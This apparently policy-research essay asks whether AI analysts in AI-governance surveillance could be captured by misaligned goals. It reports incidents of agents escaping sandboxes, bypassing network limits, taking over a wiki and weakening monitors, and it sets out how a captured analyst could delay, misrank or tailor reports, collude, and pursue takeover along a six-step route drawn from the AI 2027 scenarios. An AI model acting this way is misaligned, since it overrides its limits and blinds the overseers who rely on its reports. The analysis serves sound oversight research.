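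A gap in coverage affects the Bayesian calculation much as capture does. Suppose inspectors detect 90 per cent of violations at declared sites and none at secret ones, and half of all violators would use a secret site. Inspectors would then miss 55 per cent of violations. If the chance of a violation was 5 per cent beforehand, a report of no violation lowers it to 2.8 per cent, which is slightly higher than the risk left by a 50 per cent chance of capture in the first example. Similarly, an honest analyst that reads every log from every registered data centre would miss violations at unregistered ones, if developers could build them.

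After Iraq, governments negotiated stronger agreements called Additional Protocols, which give inspectors access to many more places. The IAEA now makes stronger or weaker negative findings depending on how much it has checked. It reports that in 2024, 137 countries had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. For 75 of them, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For 61, it drew that conclusion only about declared material, because it had not finished checking for undeclared material and activities. The number with the full conclusion was still 75 in 2026, according to an EU statement to the agency's board.

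The IAEA also states when its evidence is weak or out of date. It warns that its ability to reach "a credible and soundly-based" conclusion is significantly affected for countries with an old form of agreement for small quantities of nuclear material. In November 2025 it reported that its verification of Iran's declared stock of highly enriched uranium was overdue (IAEA, 2025), so an earlier clean report doesn't show where that material is now.

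Baker finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures. This is encouraging, but it is also a report of nothing found, so it would not include a failure that nobody discovered. The systems also faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating. If a system caught three cheats out of three, its miss rate could still be as high as 63 per cent, by the same statistics that gave a limit of 1 per cent for 300 tests.

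### How much doubt to accept

Even an honest report leaves some risk, and somebody has to decide whether it is too much. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides needed on-site inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the Americans wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. Neither came from a seismologist, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

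Officials who rely on AI analysts would have to make the same kind of judgement about capture. In the first example, a government that will accept a 1 per cent risk of a hidden project after a clean report can tolerate up to about a 15 per cent chance of capture. If it will accept only 0.5 per cent, it can tolerate only about a 5 per cent chance of capture. No experiment can yet show that an analyst meets either standard, so two governments could in good faith draw opposite conclusions from the same test results.

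They could also do so in bad faith. In the test-ban debate, opponents seized on the possibility that a country might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley notes that the method was real, but estimates of how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions, and each side chose the ones that suited it. The possibility of capture would suit such opponents even better, because nobody can prove that an analyst has no hidden goals. Daley adds that demanding more certainty usually means more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. The inspected state then restricts access, so the uncertainty remains.

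Politics also affects how much checking a treaty contains. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored the verification measures in 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19, while START I, a treaty on American and Soviet nuclear arms, scored 59. Wan and colleagues think the political conditions of the negotiations explain the exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does.

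A dispute in 2026 shows how a careful negative report can help. In February, US officials accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The CTBTO (2026), which runs the worldwide network of test-ban sensors, replied that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time. It added that the network could miss explosions smaller than about 500 tonnes of TNT, or roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. Detecting those would require other methods, which the organisation can use only once the full test-ban treaty enters into force.

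Eleven days later, after more questions from the press, the CTBTO added that its sensors had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, far below the 500-tonne limit. Its head, Robert Floyd, said these data alone could not establish the cause with confidence, according to National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test, but noted that if the accusation was true, China must have muffled the explosion.

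The organisation's two statements are compatible, but the second is much more useful. It includes the faint signals as well as the conclusion, so outsiders can look for other evidence from the same place and minute. It doesn't settle whether China tested a weapon, but governments can learn from it exactly which kind of test the sensors could have missed.

### What a credible negative report should contain

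A report from an AI-run surveillance system could follow the same practice. The figures in this example are invented.

| Part of the report | What it might state |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The analyst received logs from 38 of 40 registered data centres, for 97 per cent of the month. It received nothing from unregistered sites. |
| Test results | The agency planted 300 violations of six kinds, and the analyst reported all of them. In a separate trial, the same model distinguished planted records from real ones with a score of 0.6. |
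| Independent re-examination | Human inspectors and a model from another developer reread 5,000 records that the analyst had filed as routine. They found no violations. |
| Blind spots | The system cannot identify training runs that use fewer than 2,000 chips, or larger runs that an operator splits between several companies. |

The analyst should not write this report, because it could exaggerate its coverage as easily as it could hide a violation. The agency can get the coverage figures from the equipment that delivers the logs, and the test results from the staff who planted the violations.

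The coverage figures should list the missing sites and hours separately. If two of 40 data centres sent no data, the cause might be a technical fault, but an operator there might also have had something to hide. The report also needs an expiry date, after which officials should stop relying on it.

Alongside the test results, the agency should report a score for how well the model recognises tests, because 300 passes are much weaker evidence without it. The agency should measure this on the same model, with the same instructions and tools, and treat a low score with some caution because the model may have concealed its ability. It should also say whether anyone at the watched sites knew about the tests.

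Re-examiners should choose the sample themselves and work from the original evidence, not the analyst's summaries. Even then, a clean sample of 5,000 shows only that fewer than about 0.06 per cent of the routine records contain a violation. At 10 million records a day, that could still mean 6,000 violations daily. The re-examination is therefore more valuable if part of it focuses on areas that other sources give reason to suspect. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes a similar practice in nuclear inspection, where the IAEA compares a state's declarations with its own inspectors' findings and with outside information, such as news reports and tips from other states. An AI agency could also use hardware records that the analyst cannot alter.

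The blind spots should include weak signals that fell below the alarm threshold, like the two small tremors in 2020, and the chance of capture that the conclusion assumes. If one official puts that chance at 10 per cent and another puts it at 50 per cent, their estimates of the remaining risk can differ by a factor of more than three, even if they accept every other figure in the report.

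## Why do oversight methods from a single laboratory not carry over to a whole society?

An AI company that monitors its own models could supply most of the information needed for a credible negative report. It knows which systems it runs, keeps their logs, and can plant tests without asking anyone's permission. Research on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, is mostly designed for such a company. It makes seven assumptions about the overseer that hold at least roughly inside a laboratory. A regulator or treaty organisation watching a whole society could rely on very few of them.

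| What AI control assumes about the overseer | What an agency watching a society would have |
|---|---|
| It owns the watched systems | Access that other owners grant, often reluctantly |
| It sees their full logs | Whatever the operators record and hand over |
| It can pause them and undo what they did | A power to order a pause, and little power to undo anything |
| It has a weaker model that it trusts | Models from the companies and states it watches, or from their rivals |
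| It has people to audit a useful share of the work | At the illustrative agency, time to read one record in 5,000 |
| It knows which tasks are permitted | Laws with exceptions, and uses that nobody foresaw |
| It answers to one principal | A legislature, courts and perhaps several rival governments |

This section uses OpenAI as its example of a laboratory because the company described its own monitoring in some detail during 2026. Most of the figures come from the company.

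### Owning the systems and holding the logs

OpenAI's monitoring begins with small classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to AI investigators, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the October 2026 version, in which a reviewer model also reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the events and can check what the monitored agent's task was for. For sensitive work, another automated stage compares the transcript with network records before alerting a person, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*.

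An outside agency could use few of a laboratory's oversight methods. A classifier that reads a model's internal activity has to run alongside the model on the developer's machines, with access to the closely guarded weights. An agency would more likely receive power readings and whatever logs the operator kept. OpenAI recommends storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This protects a company that owns the disks more than it protects an agency, which would have to trust the operator to record the transcripts accurately.

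Incomplete logs make it easier for an AI analyst to withhold a report. If a few sites send partial data every week, a suspicious record can go missing, and officials won't know whether to blame the operator, a technical fault or the analyst. Incomplete logs also make it easier for the analyst to collude with the operator's systems, because it must keep asking them for evidence and so has a legitimate reason to communicate with them.

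Even a company that holds all the logs may not read them in time. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health-services portal. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The attack on Hugging Face in July began in evaluations where OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI later wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

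OpenAI has since replayed the recorded attack with its new monitors running. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face in the original attack. That is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has appeared.

OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that by late October the company was monitoring all internal use of its coding tool Codex, along with every reinforcement-learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI claims to cover "most" internal and external deployment settings, including every internal one that uses tools.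 So even a company that owns all the systems, and had a very public reason to hurry, still had gaps in its monitoring.

Help Net Security reports that the August system uses an estimated extra 20 per cent of the computing power that it monitors. An agency that watched a country's AI data centres this closely would need about a fifth as much computing power as they use to run their models, so it would probably monitor them less closely.

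### Stopping a system

In March 2026, OpenAI's system rated the severity of each session within 30 minutes of its end, according to AINews. For an agent that works for days, a review at the end could come days too late. By October, the company was moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for frontier training runs and internal Codex use.

A fast alert helps only if somebody acts on it. Under the August 2026 rules, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

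On 20 September, an agent in a training run had to identify the author of a blog post using a stored copy of the web, without live internet access. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot through it. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI on the failure of its safety case, the structured argument that the run was safe enough to continue. The argument relied on two assumptions, that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

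Monitoring did detect this one. DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi* gives the timeline:

- 09:50: the agent gets an answer from outside.
- 10:02: the monitor raises an alert of the highest priority.
- 10:05: a human reviewer acknowledges the alert.
- 12:34: the run is still going until this point.

The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left people confused about whether it was supposed to stop. Someone eventually stopped it by hand. Under the August rules, staff had until roughly 10:35 to dismiss the alert or pause the run, so they were about two hours late.

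OpenAI described the incident as "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, and the agent never identified the blogger. The company's review of older records was more worrying. Mediafax reports that OpenAI found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by a similar route, and that the monitoring system had not given all of them the severity rating the company expected. Some alerts were also misread. When an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, this was sometimes taken to mean that it had not got out, even though its requests had already left the sealed environment.

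These look like honest errors, but a captured analyst could hide a violation the same way, by filing it as "attempted outside access, no data obtained". That description would be accurate, and the case would go to the bottom of the queue.

OpenAI paused its frontier training for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. It has also built a "Control Room" that can stop research models' output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The switch is part of the system that runs the models, so it works even if individual research projects don't cooperate.

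An agency would have to send its order to an operator, who might be in another country, might challenge the order in court, and might be running hospital software on the same machines. Because these obstacles can slow enforcement, even a short delay in reporting is valuable to a captured analyst. Suppose a forbidden training run needs 20 more days, and the agency takes 14 days to get from a report to an enforced pause. If the analyst reports at once, the agency stops the run six days before it would finish. If the analyst waits a week, the run finishes before the pause, even though the analyst has filed a true report that was only slightly late.

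### Undoing what a system did

Even a model's owner cannot always undo what the model has done. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was competing in a public contest to train a small language model quickly. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions called for a post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted on GitHub. OpenAI soon withdrew the post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it, including one from a model made by Anthropic.

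That leak did no obvious harm, and the method was even useful. But the weights of a forbidden model would spread the same way, and a regulator that found them on the internet could punish the developer but could not get the weights back. An AI analyst that wanted the model to exist would therefore only need to withhold its report until the weights were released.

### A weaker model that the overseer trusts

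A common idea in AI control is to check a powerful system with a weaker one, because a model too limited to scheme well deserves more trust. A laboratory can usually find such a model. It keeps older ones, knows how it trained them, and has watched them work for months. It can also control the gap between its monitors and the models they check by holding back a new model that the monitors can't handle. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

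An agency doesn't control how quickly developers release stronger models. If they release a much stronger one every six months and the agency needs a year to test a new analyst, its trusted analyst will usually be two generations behind. The agency could keep that analyst and accept that the watched systems can probably fool it, or switch to a stronger one that it has hardly tested.

Choosing a supplier is just as difficult. An AI analyst supplied by a company the agency monitors would be more likely to collude with that company's systems, and one supplied by a competitor might steer enforcement towards its supplier's rivals. A government could build its own analyst, but it would need something close to a frontier laboratory, and other governments would have no reason to trust that analyst.

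Laboratories may not keep this advantage for long. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that OpenAI agents weakened one of the company's internal monitoring systems during coding tasks, and that the company had no satisfying explanation.

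### People to read the alerts

Few alerts seem to have reached people at OpenAI, at least early in the year. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that in the company's first five months of monitoring its internal coding agents, about 1,000 of tens of millions of sessions triggered a moderate-severity alert, or roughly seven a day, and none triggered the highest level. Many of the 1,000 were tests that OpenAI staff had staged. The monitor also flagged every session that employees had reported separately. This is good evidence that it catches misbehaviour employees notice, but it doesn't show whether the monitor catches what they miss.

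If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the monitor raised an alert in at most one session in 20,000. At that rate, the illustrative agency would get 500 alerts a day, and its reviewers can read 2,000. So large numbers alone don't make human review hopeless. But the agency would need an extremely low alert rate, and OpenAI's monitor achieved one with access to the agents' own reasoning, in sessions where the company's employees had mostly asked for code.

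Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, one-fiftieth of the 5 per cent that Hall and Thompson allowed their auditors, would produce 10,000 false alerts a day at the agency. If the analysts also reported 8 of the day's 10 real violations, about one alert in 1,250 would be correct. Reviewers who chose 2,000 alerts at random would see one or two of the eight. An AI would therefore have to sort the alerts, and a captured analyst could report all eight violations but rank them too low for reviewers to see.

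The laboratory's rules about pausing would also fail at this scale. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes guidelines under which a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If the agency treated all its alerts this way, it would stop about 8,000 workloads a day, nearly all of them innocent. A government would not tolerate that for long and would probably let an AI decide which alerts were serious enough to trigger a pause. The analyst would then control the pauses as well as the alert queue.

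OpenAI partly addresses missed violations by rechecking a random 5 per cent of the activity that its first classifiers clear, because it is still finding out whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. At the agency, 5 per cent would be 500,000 records a day, or 250 times what the human reviewers can read. OpenAI itself has the reviewer model, not people, check the sample, so although this is a good check on a weak classifier, it is a poor check on a reviewer model with its own goals.

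### What happens to alerts in real mass screening

Banks already screen payments on a national scale. In the United States, their software flags unusual transactions, employees examine them, and the banks send suspicious activity reports to FinCEN, a bureau of the Treasury. FinCEN received about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

For its 2018 report *Getting to Effectiveness*, the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, asked 19 banks what happened to their alerts. In 2017 the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 reports, equal to 4 per cent of the alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up about 4 per cent of the reports. If that rate held for all the banks, about one alert in 625 led to an inquiry. Europol, the European Union's police agency, found in its 2017 study *From Suspicion to Action* that investigators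 took about 10 per cent of European reports further.

The American figure probably makes the reports look less useful than they are, because the banks that supplied it pay for the screening and want to do less of it, and because police can search the reports without contacting the bank. But it does show that when alerts are plentiful, bank employees discard most of them and investigators then choose a small share of the rest. An AI-run surveillance system would give both jobs to AI analysts.

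Scanning for child sexual abuse material is easier in one respect, because much of it compares files with digital fingerprints of known images and requires no judgement about what a picture means. Still, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of such material, received about 36 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. It passes reports on to police forces around the world. Germany's federal police received roughly 205,000 in 2024 and judged that nearly half contained nothing criminal under German law. That share may overstate the false-alarm rate, since some of those reports may have correctly matched material that is illegal elsewhere.

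If only one case in a million were a violation, an agency's alerts would be far less reliable than the German ones. The agency would also have no equivalent of the platforms' lists of known images to match against, except in simple cases such as a model that isn't on an approved list. Banks and platforms can't supply the miss rate, the figure an agency would most want, because hardly anyone investigates the payments and pictures that raised no alert.

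A bank risks a large fine if it fails to report a money launderer but very little if it reports an innocent customer, so it has good reason to report too much. An agency that punished its AI analysts only for missed cases should expect them to report too much as well.

### Knowing what is allowed

OpenAI could recognise the breach on 20 September because it had a simple rule that the agent was not supposed to reach the live internet. A single response from outside therefore proved that something was wrong, whatever the agent was trying to do. An ordinary data centre exchanges data with the outside world all day, nearly all of it legitimate, so outside contact alone does not prove a breach there.

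Permission can be unclear even inside a laboratory. The model that posted its results on GitHub broke OpenAI's instruction but followed the contest's. OpenAI also found that an agent's steps can each look acceptable yet lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. It therefore built a monitor that reads the entire session and can pause it so the user can decide whether to continue.

In a society, a sequence of actions may be spread across systems with different owners. A developer could rent chips from three cloud companies, buy training data from a fourth and test the finished model at a university. Each organization's logs would look normal and show only part of the activity. To see the pattern, an analyst would need all the records and would have to judge what the developer was trying to do. Officials would find that judgment hard to check.

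Vague rules help an analyst steer enforcement. Suppose a treaty bans training "for military purposes", and two developers each train a model that can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army. The analyst can call one model a logistics tool and the other a military planning system without misstating any facts. A laboratory avoids much of this problem because researchers can usually ask the people who set the task what they meant. Asking a treaty's negotiators may not settle the meaning, since they may have chosen the vague wording because they disagreed.

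### Answering to one principal

Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers review the safety case for a training run, and each can veto the run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, though it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". An internal advisory group and a committee of the board may also review OpenAI's decisions about risk. These reviewers can disagree, but they work for one organisation, which can settle their disagreements.

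A single laboratory can decide for itself how serious an incident was. When OpenAI replayed a small set of old sessions with its new safeguards, the safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, an agent tried without a good reason to log into other employees' machines, but failed. That rating may be fair inside one company, but if the machines had belonged to a competitor or a foreign ministry, their owners would probably have judged the attempts more serious.

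An agency with several principals would have to decide whose judgement counts, and its voting rule would affect which form of capture is easiest. Suppose five governments supervise a treaty, and an AI analyst has an independent 20 per cent chance of persuading each of them to see a case its way. If any one government can block a penalty, the analyst needs only one ally to protect a friend, and has a 67 per cent chance of finding one. Its chance of harming a rival is the same if any one government can impose a penalty. A majority rule would cut both chances to about 6 per cent, but powerful states rarely agree to let a majority overrule them on security.

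An analyst that reports to five governments can tailor its reports to each one. It might stress a site's power use to a government that fears a secret project, and stress the lack of firm proof to one that fears a false accusation. A single principal would have both versions and could compare them, but separate governments won't notice the difference unless they share their copies.

Laboratories have some conflicts of interest too, since the managers responsible for a training run usually want it to finish. To counter this, OpenAI's guidelines include safety cases and incident response in those managers' performance reviews.

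### What a society has and a laboratory lacks

So far the comparison favours the laboratory, but a society has people who want to expose what a company would rather keep quiet. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI agents took over a little-used wiki for German software developers. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on the site, which had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that they rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. The company then promised a framework for disclosing such cases.

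This is an advantage over a laboratory, where the monitors, reviewers and managers all have the same employer. But it depended on luck, because the agents had written on a public website that kept its history. A forbidden training run inside a closed data centre would leave nothing for outsiders to reconstruct.

Physical limits help most when a data centre is undeclared. If a training run uses 100,000 chips and each draws 1.5 kilowatts with its share of the cooling, the site needs 150 megawatts. A power company has to supply that, someone has to build the hall, and satellites can photograph it. An AI analyst can leave the site out of its reports, but it can't hide the electricity use from the company that bills for it. Physical limits help a laboratory much less, because a misbehaving agent there runs on machines that are already busy with permitted work. The agency has the same problem once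 it knows about a site, because it can tell from a meter that a declared data centre is working hard but can learn little about what the centre is working on.

Rival watchers with their own evidence can be useful for the same reason as the power company. A competitor may notice that another developer's chip orders don't match its declared projects, and a foreign intelligence service may have a source among the staff. A captured analyst would have to keep its reports consistent with all of this evidence without knowing what the others had found. If every watcher read the same analyst's summaries, their rivalry would provide almost no additional check.

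Courts offer the best protection against AI analysts steering enforcement. A developer under investigation can demand the evidence, call its own experts and ask how often the agency has investigated its competitors. The answer could reveal that an analyst had searched one company's records ten times as thoroughly as another's. But someone has to bring a case, and when an analyst withholds a report, the people harmed usually don't know. Under a treaty between rival states, there may be no court that either side would obey.

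All these checks are slow. Reporters, judges and rival governments take weeks or months to establish what happened, and OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about an intrusion that its own logs had recorded. That may be fast enough to correct a surveillance system that misreports for years, but far too slow if one hidden training run could do irreversible damage.

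## Could captured surveillance lead to an AI takeover, and would no surveillance be safer?

The worst irreversible outcome would be an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of society and people can't take it back. Christiano's story of a world without bad news ends in one. But AI analysts only write reports, and it isn't obvious how even ten years of false reports would give them control of a country.

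### From false reports to control

A takeover that began with captured surveillance would probably go through six steps:

1. Officials learn nearly everything they know about AI development from analysts whose reports serve the analysts' own ends. This is capture itself, and it takes only false or missing information.
2. The authority obeys the findings. It shuts down what the analysts accuse and leaves alone what they clear. The analysts need no force of their own, because they direct the authority's.
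3. Rivals disappear. Enforcement closes the laboratories whose models could replace or expose the analysts, while a project they favour continues unreported. Information is still enough.
4. The analysts see attempts to correct them early. Officials who want a replacement must commission a new model, test it and discuss the results, and the surveillance may cover all of that. The analysts could accuse the new model's developer before the tests begin. This again takes only information, but the system has to watch the reformers as well as the developers.
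5. The analysts, or an AI they have protected, gain control of data centres, factories, power grids or weapons. False reports can prepare the way, but somebody must then hand over the controls, or the AI must break in.
6. People find out, try to take back control and fail. This takes force, or control of something people can't live without.

A government at the end of step 4 is badly misinformed, but it still has its army and can cut the power. The scope of the surveillance matters most at that step. Bostrom's neck-worn tags would record a private conversation about replacing the analysts. Cankaya's network devices would not record it, because they cover only the traffic in a data centre.

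### The treaty in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes a takeover in detail. In both of its endings, AI systems design and enforce a treaty between the United States and China.

In the ending where the United States keeps racing, its AI (Agent-5) and China's (DeepCent-2) are both misaligned. They have different goals but secretly agree to support each other against humans. Each warns its own military that the other side has terrifying new weapons, and both militaries come to rely more on AI. By the end of 2028, factories managed by AI make a million robots a month. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace deal in which both countries will replace them with a common successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both nations to flourish. International monitors watch the United States switch its chips to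 the new AI. They can confirm which AI the chips are running, but not its goals. Consensus-1 has inherited the goals of both predecessors, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

In the ending where the United States slows down, its AI, Safer-4, is aligned, but China's DeepCent-2 is not. In June 2028 American diplomats offer China a set of tests that would expose DeepCent-2. Chinese officials have older models build and run the tests, which find nothing wrong. The Americans suspect sabotage, since DeepCent-2 may have been in charge of security at the data centres for some time.

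A month later, the two AIs make a bargain of their own. Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. They also draft a public peace treaty as a decoy. Consensus-1 will enforce both agreements and keep to their terms despite any later order or retraining. New chips will be able to run only Consensus-1. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, but DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. Around 2030, China's AI systems sabotage the government's attempt to suppress protests, and the government falls in a bloodless coup.

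*AI 2027* gives only limited support to the six-step route. In the racing ending, the AIs run the factories and much of the military before anyone signs a treaty, so step 5 comes first. The treaty then removes the last rival and reassures the public. The AIs design the treaty's enforcement themselves rather than capturing an existing surveillance system. The failed tests in China are closer to capture, but by then DeepCent-2 was also deeply integrated into the Chinese military. The scenario shows how AI-designed verification could complete a takeover, but not how surveillance alone could start one. Because the scenario is fiction, it is evidence only of what its authors find plausible.

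### What the scenario's authors have written since

In a later scenario from the same group, AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the US government orders two companies' AIs, the aligned Elara-3 and the misaligned Agent-4, to examine each other. Agent-4 has already removed the most incriminating entries from its own logs, and it draws attention to whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3's. Human scientists find the results ambiguous. The President shuts Agent-4 down anyway, judging it more likely than not to be misaligned, but Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it.

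More than a dozen governments later adopt leaked copies of Agent-4, and some let it aim their drones and missiles. Even then, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally estimate that a takeover has only a 10 per cent chance of success, so they negotiate. The resulting treaty shuts down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power for several months and requires mass surveillance to find hidden data centres and biological laboratories. Consensus-1 again enforces both the treaty and a secret bargain. Humanity survives, but the two misaligned AIs get three-quarters of space.

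The author writes that leaders wrongly trust Consensus-1 because the AIs are clever enough to trick them, the main alternative is war, and the leaders think the treaty is much narrower than it is. He also tried two other endings, one without Consensus-1 and one where it served many nations, but neither worked. He writes that this may reflect his own lack of imagination, since he took the idea from *AI 2027*. The fact that both scenarios include an AI-designed treaty is therefore weak evidence that events would tend that way.

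In a comment on the new scenario, Kokotajlo admits a flaw in the slower ending of *AI 2027*, where the misaligned Agent-4 accepts being shut down. He thinks it would probably have found some way to resist. AI Futures also notes that 2027 is not the team's median forecast for superhuman AI, though the team considered it the most likely year when *AI 2027* was published.

### Could people stop it?

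AI analysts have no soldiers or robots. They can use the authority's force in steps 2 and 3, because police will close a laboratory that the analysts accuse in a report. But officials who would close a data centre because of a report would not also hand over an army. In *AI 2027*, the AIs control weapons because generals put them in charge. A government could refuse to do that and still keep its AI analysts.

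Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, questions the takeover itself. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that the scenario gives the leading AI nearly unlimited powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are. He thinks people could defend themselves under three conditions:

- Local authorities run physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control them all.
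- Consensus-1 cannot hack everyone's defences at once.
- It does not control public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare a defence.

A single worldwide surveillance system would make at least the first condition harder to meet. Buterin himself warns that a powerful AI could subvert defences run from the top and use them to attack.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, concedes that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in his scenario, but still thinks humanity would be in a grim position. In the discussion under his post, Abram Demski objects that the new defences would come from the same AIs that were planning the takeover, which could build them badly or not at all. Tom Davidson replies that doing so might expose the AIs. People could ask an AI for the 50 most promising defences and compare its list with one made by human experts to see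 what it had left out. Kokotajlo doubts that enough people would agree on what an omission meant. Davidson's test seems worth running, but it would catch only omissions that human experts could recognise.

People could also switch the analysts off, and nothing in the first four steps physically prevents it. But they would need a reason to, and most of their information comes from the analysts. They would also lose the reports. Suppose two rival states have stopped building dangerous AI, and each relies on the same analysts for evidence about the other. If one state switches them off for a month, the other will wonder what it is doing. Both might therefore keep analysts they partly distrust. A shutdown can also come too late, as it does for Agent-4, though it would be much harder for an analyst to copy itself elsewhere from a sealed computer that is allowed to send out only verdicts.

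If rival states ran separate surveillance systems, a captured analyst in one country could not hide a project from the others. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in Kokotajlo's discussion, thinks that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Another commenter suggests that one of them might do better by siding with people in exchange for perhaps 80 per cent of all future resources. Thane Ruthenis answers that people couldn't verify or enforce such a deal. But the AIs in *AI 2027* don't trust each other either, and they need a common successor and new chips around the world to enforce their own deal. Analysts that couldn't arrange these things would struggle to make a lasting deal. So separate systems look like a serious obstacle for AI analysts far less capable than a superintelligence.

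Lastly, an AI capable of all six steps might have an easier route to takeover. It could hack a military network or persuade a government to let it run one. This seems right for a superintelligence, which might not use surveillance at all. A less capable AI would gain more from capturing a surveillance system, which comes with secret data, official trust and the power to have others punished. The danger is therefore greatest from an AI that can mislead officials for years but couldn't take over without their trust. Nobody knows how long AI development would stay at that level.

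### The case for taking the risk

Without surveillance, a dangerous project might go undetected until it was too late. The proposal for an international AI agency therefore includes a last resort. If the agency believes that someone will soon release a catastrophically dangerous AI, and persuasion and inspections have failed, governments might use advanced AI, including AI-designed surveillance, to stop the release. They should use a system that is very likely to be safe. If they have none, they might accept a real risk that their own AI is misaligned, because the AI they want to stop is even more likely to cause a catastrophe.

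The proposal sets a high bar for this decision, because anyone in that position may be biased towards thinking the world is better off if they act first. A modest bias would be enough to reverse the decision. Suppose the agency puts the risk from its own system at 10 per cent and the risk from the other project at 20 per cent, when the true figures are 20 and 15 per cent. It would choose the more dangerous option by acting.

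The agency's AI analysts would also supply much of the evidence about the other project. Captured analysts that wanted more power could exaggerate the threat until the agency turned to its last resort. If the agency has reason to doubt its analysts, it should not take that step on their evidence alone.

### When would surveillance be worth it?

A calculation with invented figures shows how the two risks compare. Suppose that without surveillance there is a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe from a dangerous AI project. If honest surveillance detects 90 per cent of such projects, and detection always prevents the catastrophe, the risk falls to 2 per cent. Captured surveillance prevents nothing, so the 20 per cent risk remains, and capture adds 50 percentage points, for a total of 70 per cent.

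Let B be the risk without surveillance, d the share of dangerous projects that honest surveillance detects, T the risk that capture adds, and c the chance of capture. Surveillance is the safer choice if the risk it removes when honest outweighs the risk it adds when captured:

(1 − c) × B × d > c × T, which means c < B × d / (B × d + T)

With these figures, c must be below 0.18 / 0.68, or about 26 per cent. The table shows how this limit changes with the other inputs.

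| Risk without surveillance | Dangerous projects detected | Risk added by capture | Surveillance is safer if the chance of capture is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 50 points | 26% |
| 5% | 90% | 50 points | 8% |
| 50% | 90% | 50 points | 47% |
| 20% | 50% | 50 points | 17% |
| 20% | 90% | 10 points | 64% |
| 20% | 90% | 80 points | 18% |

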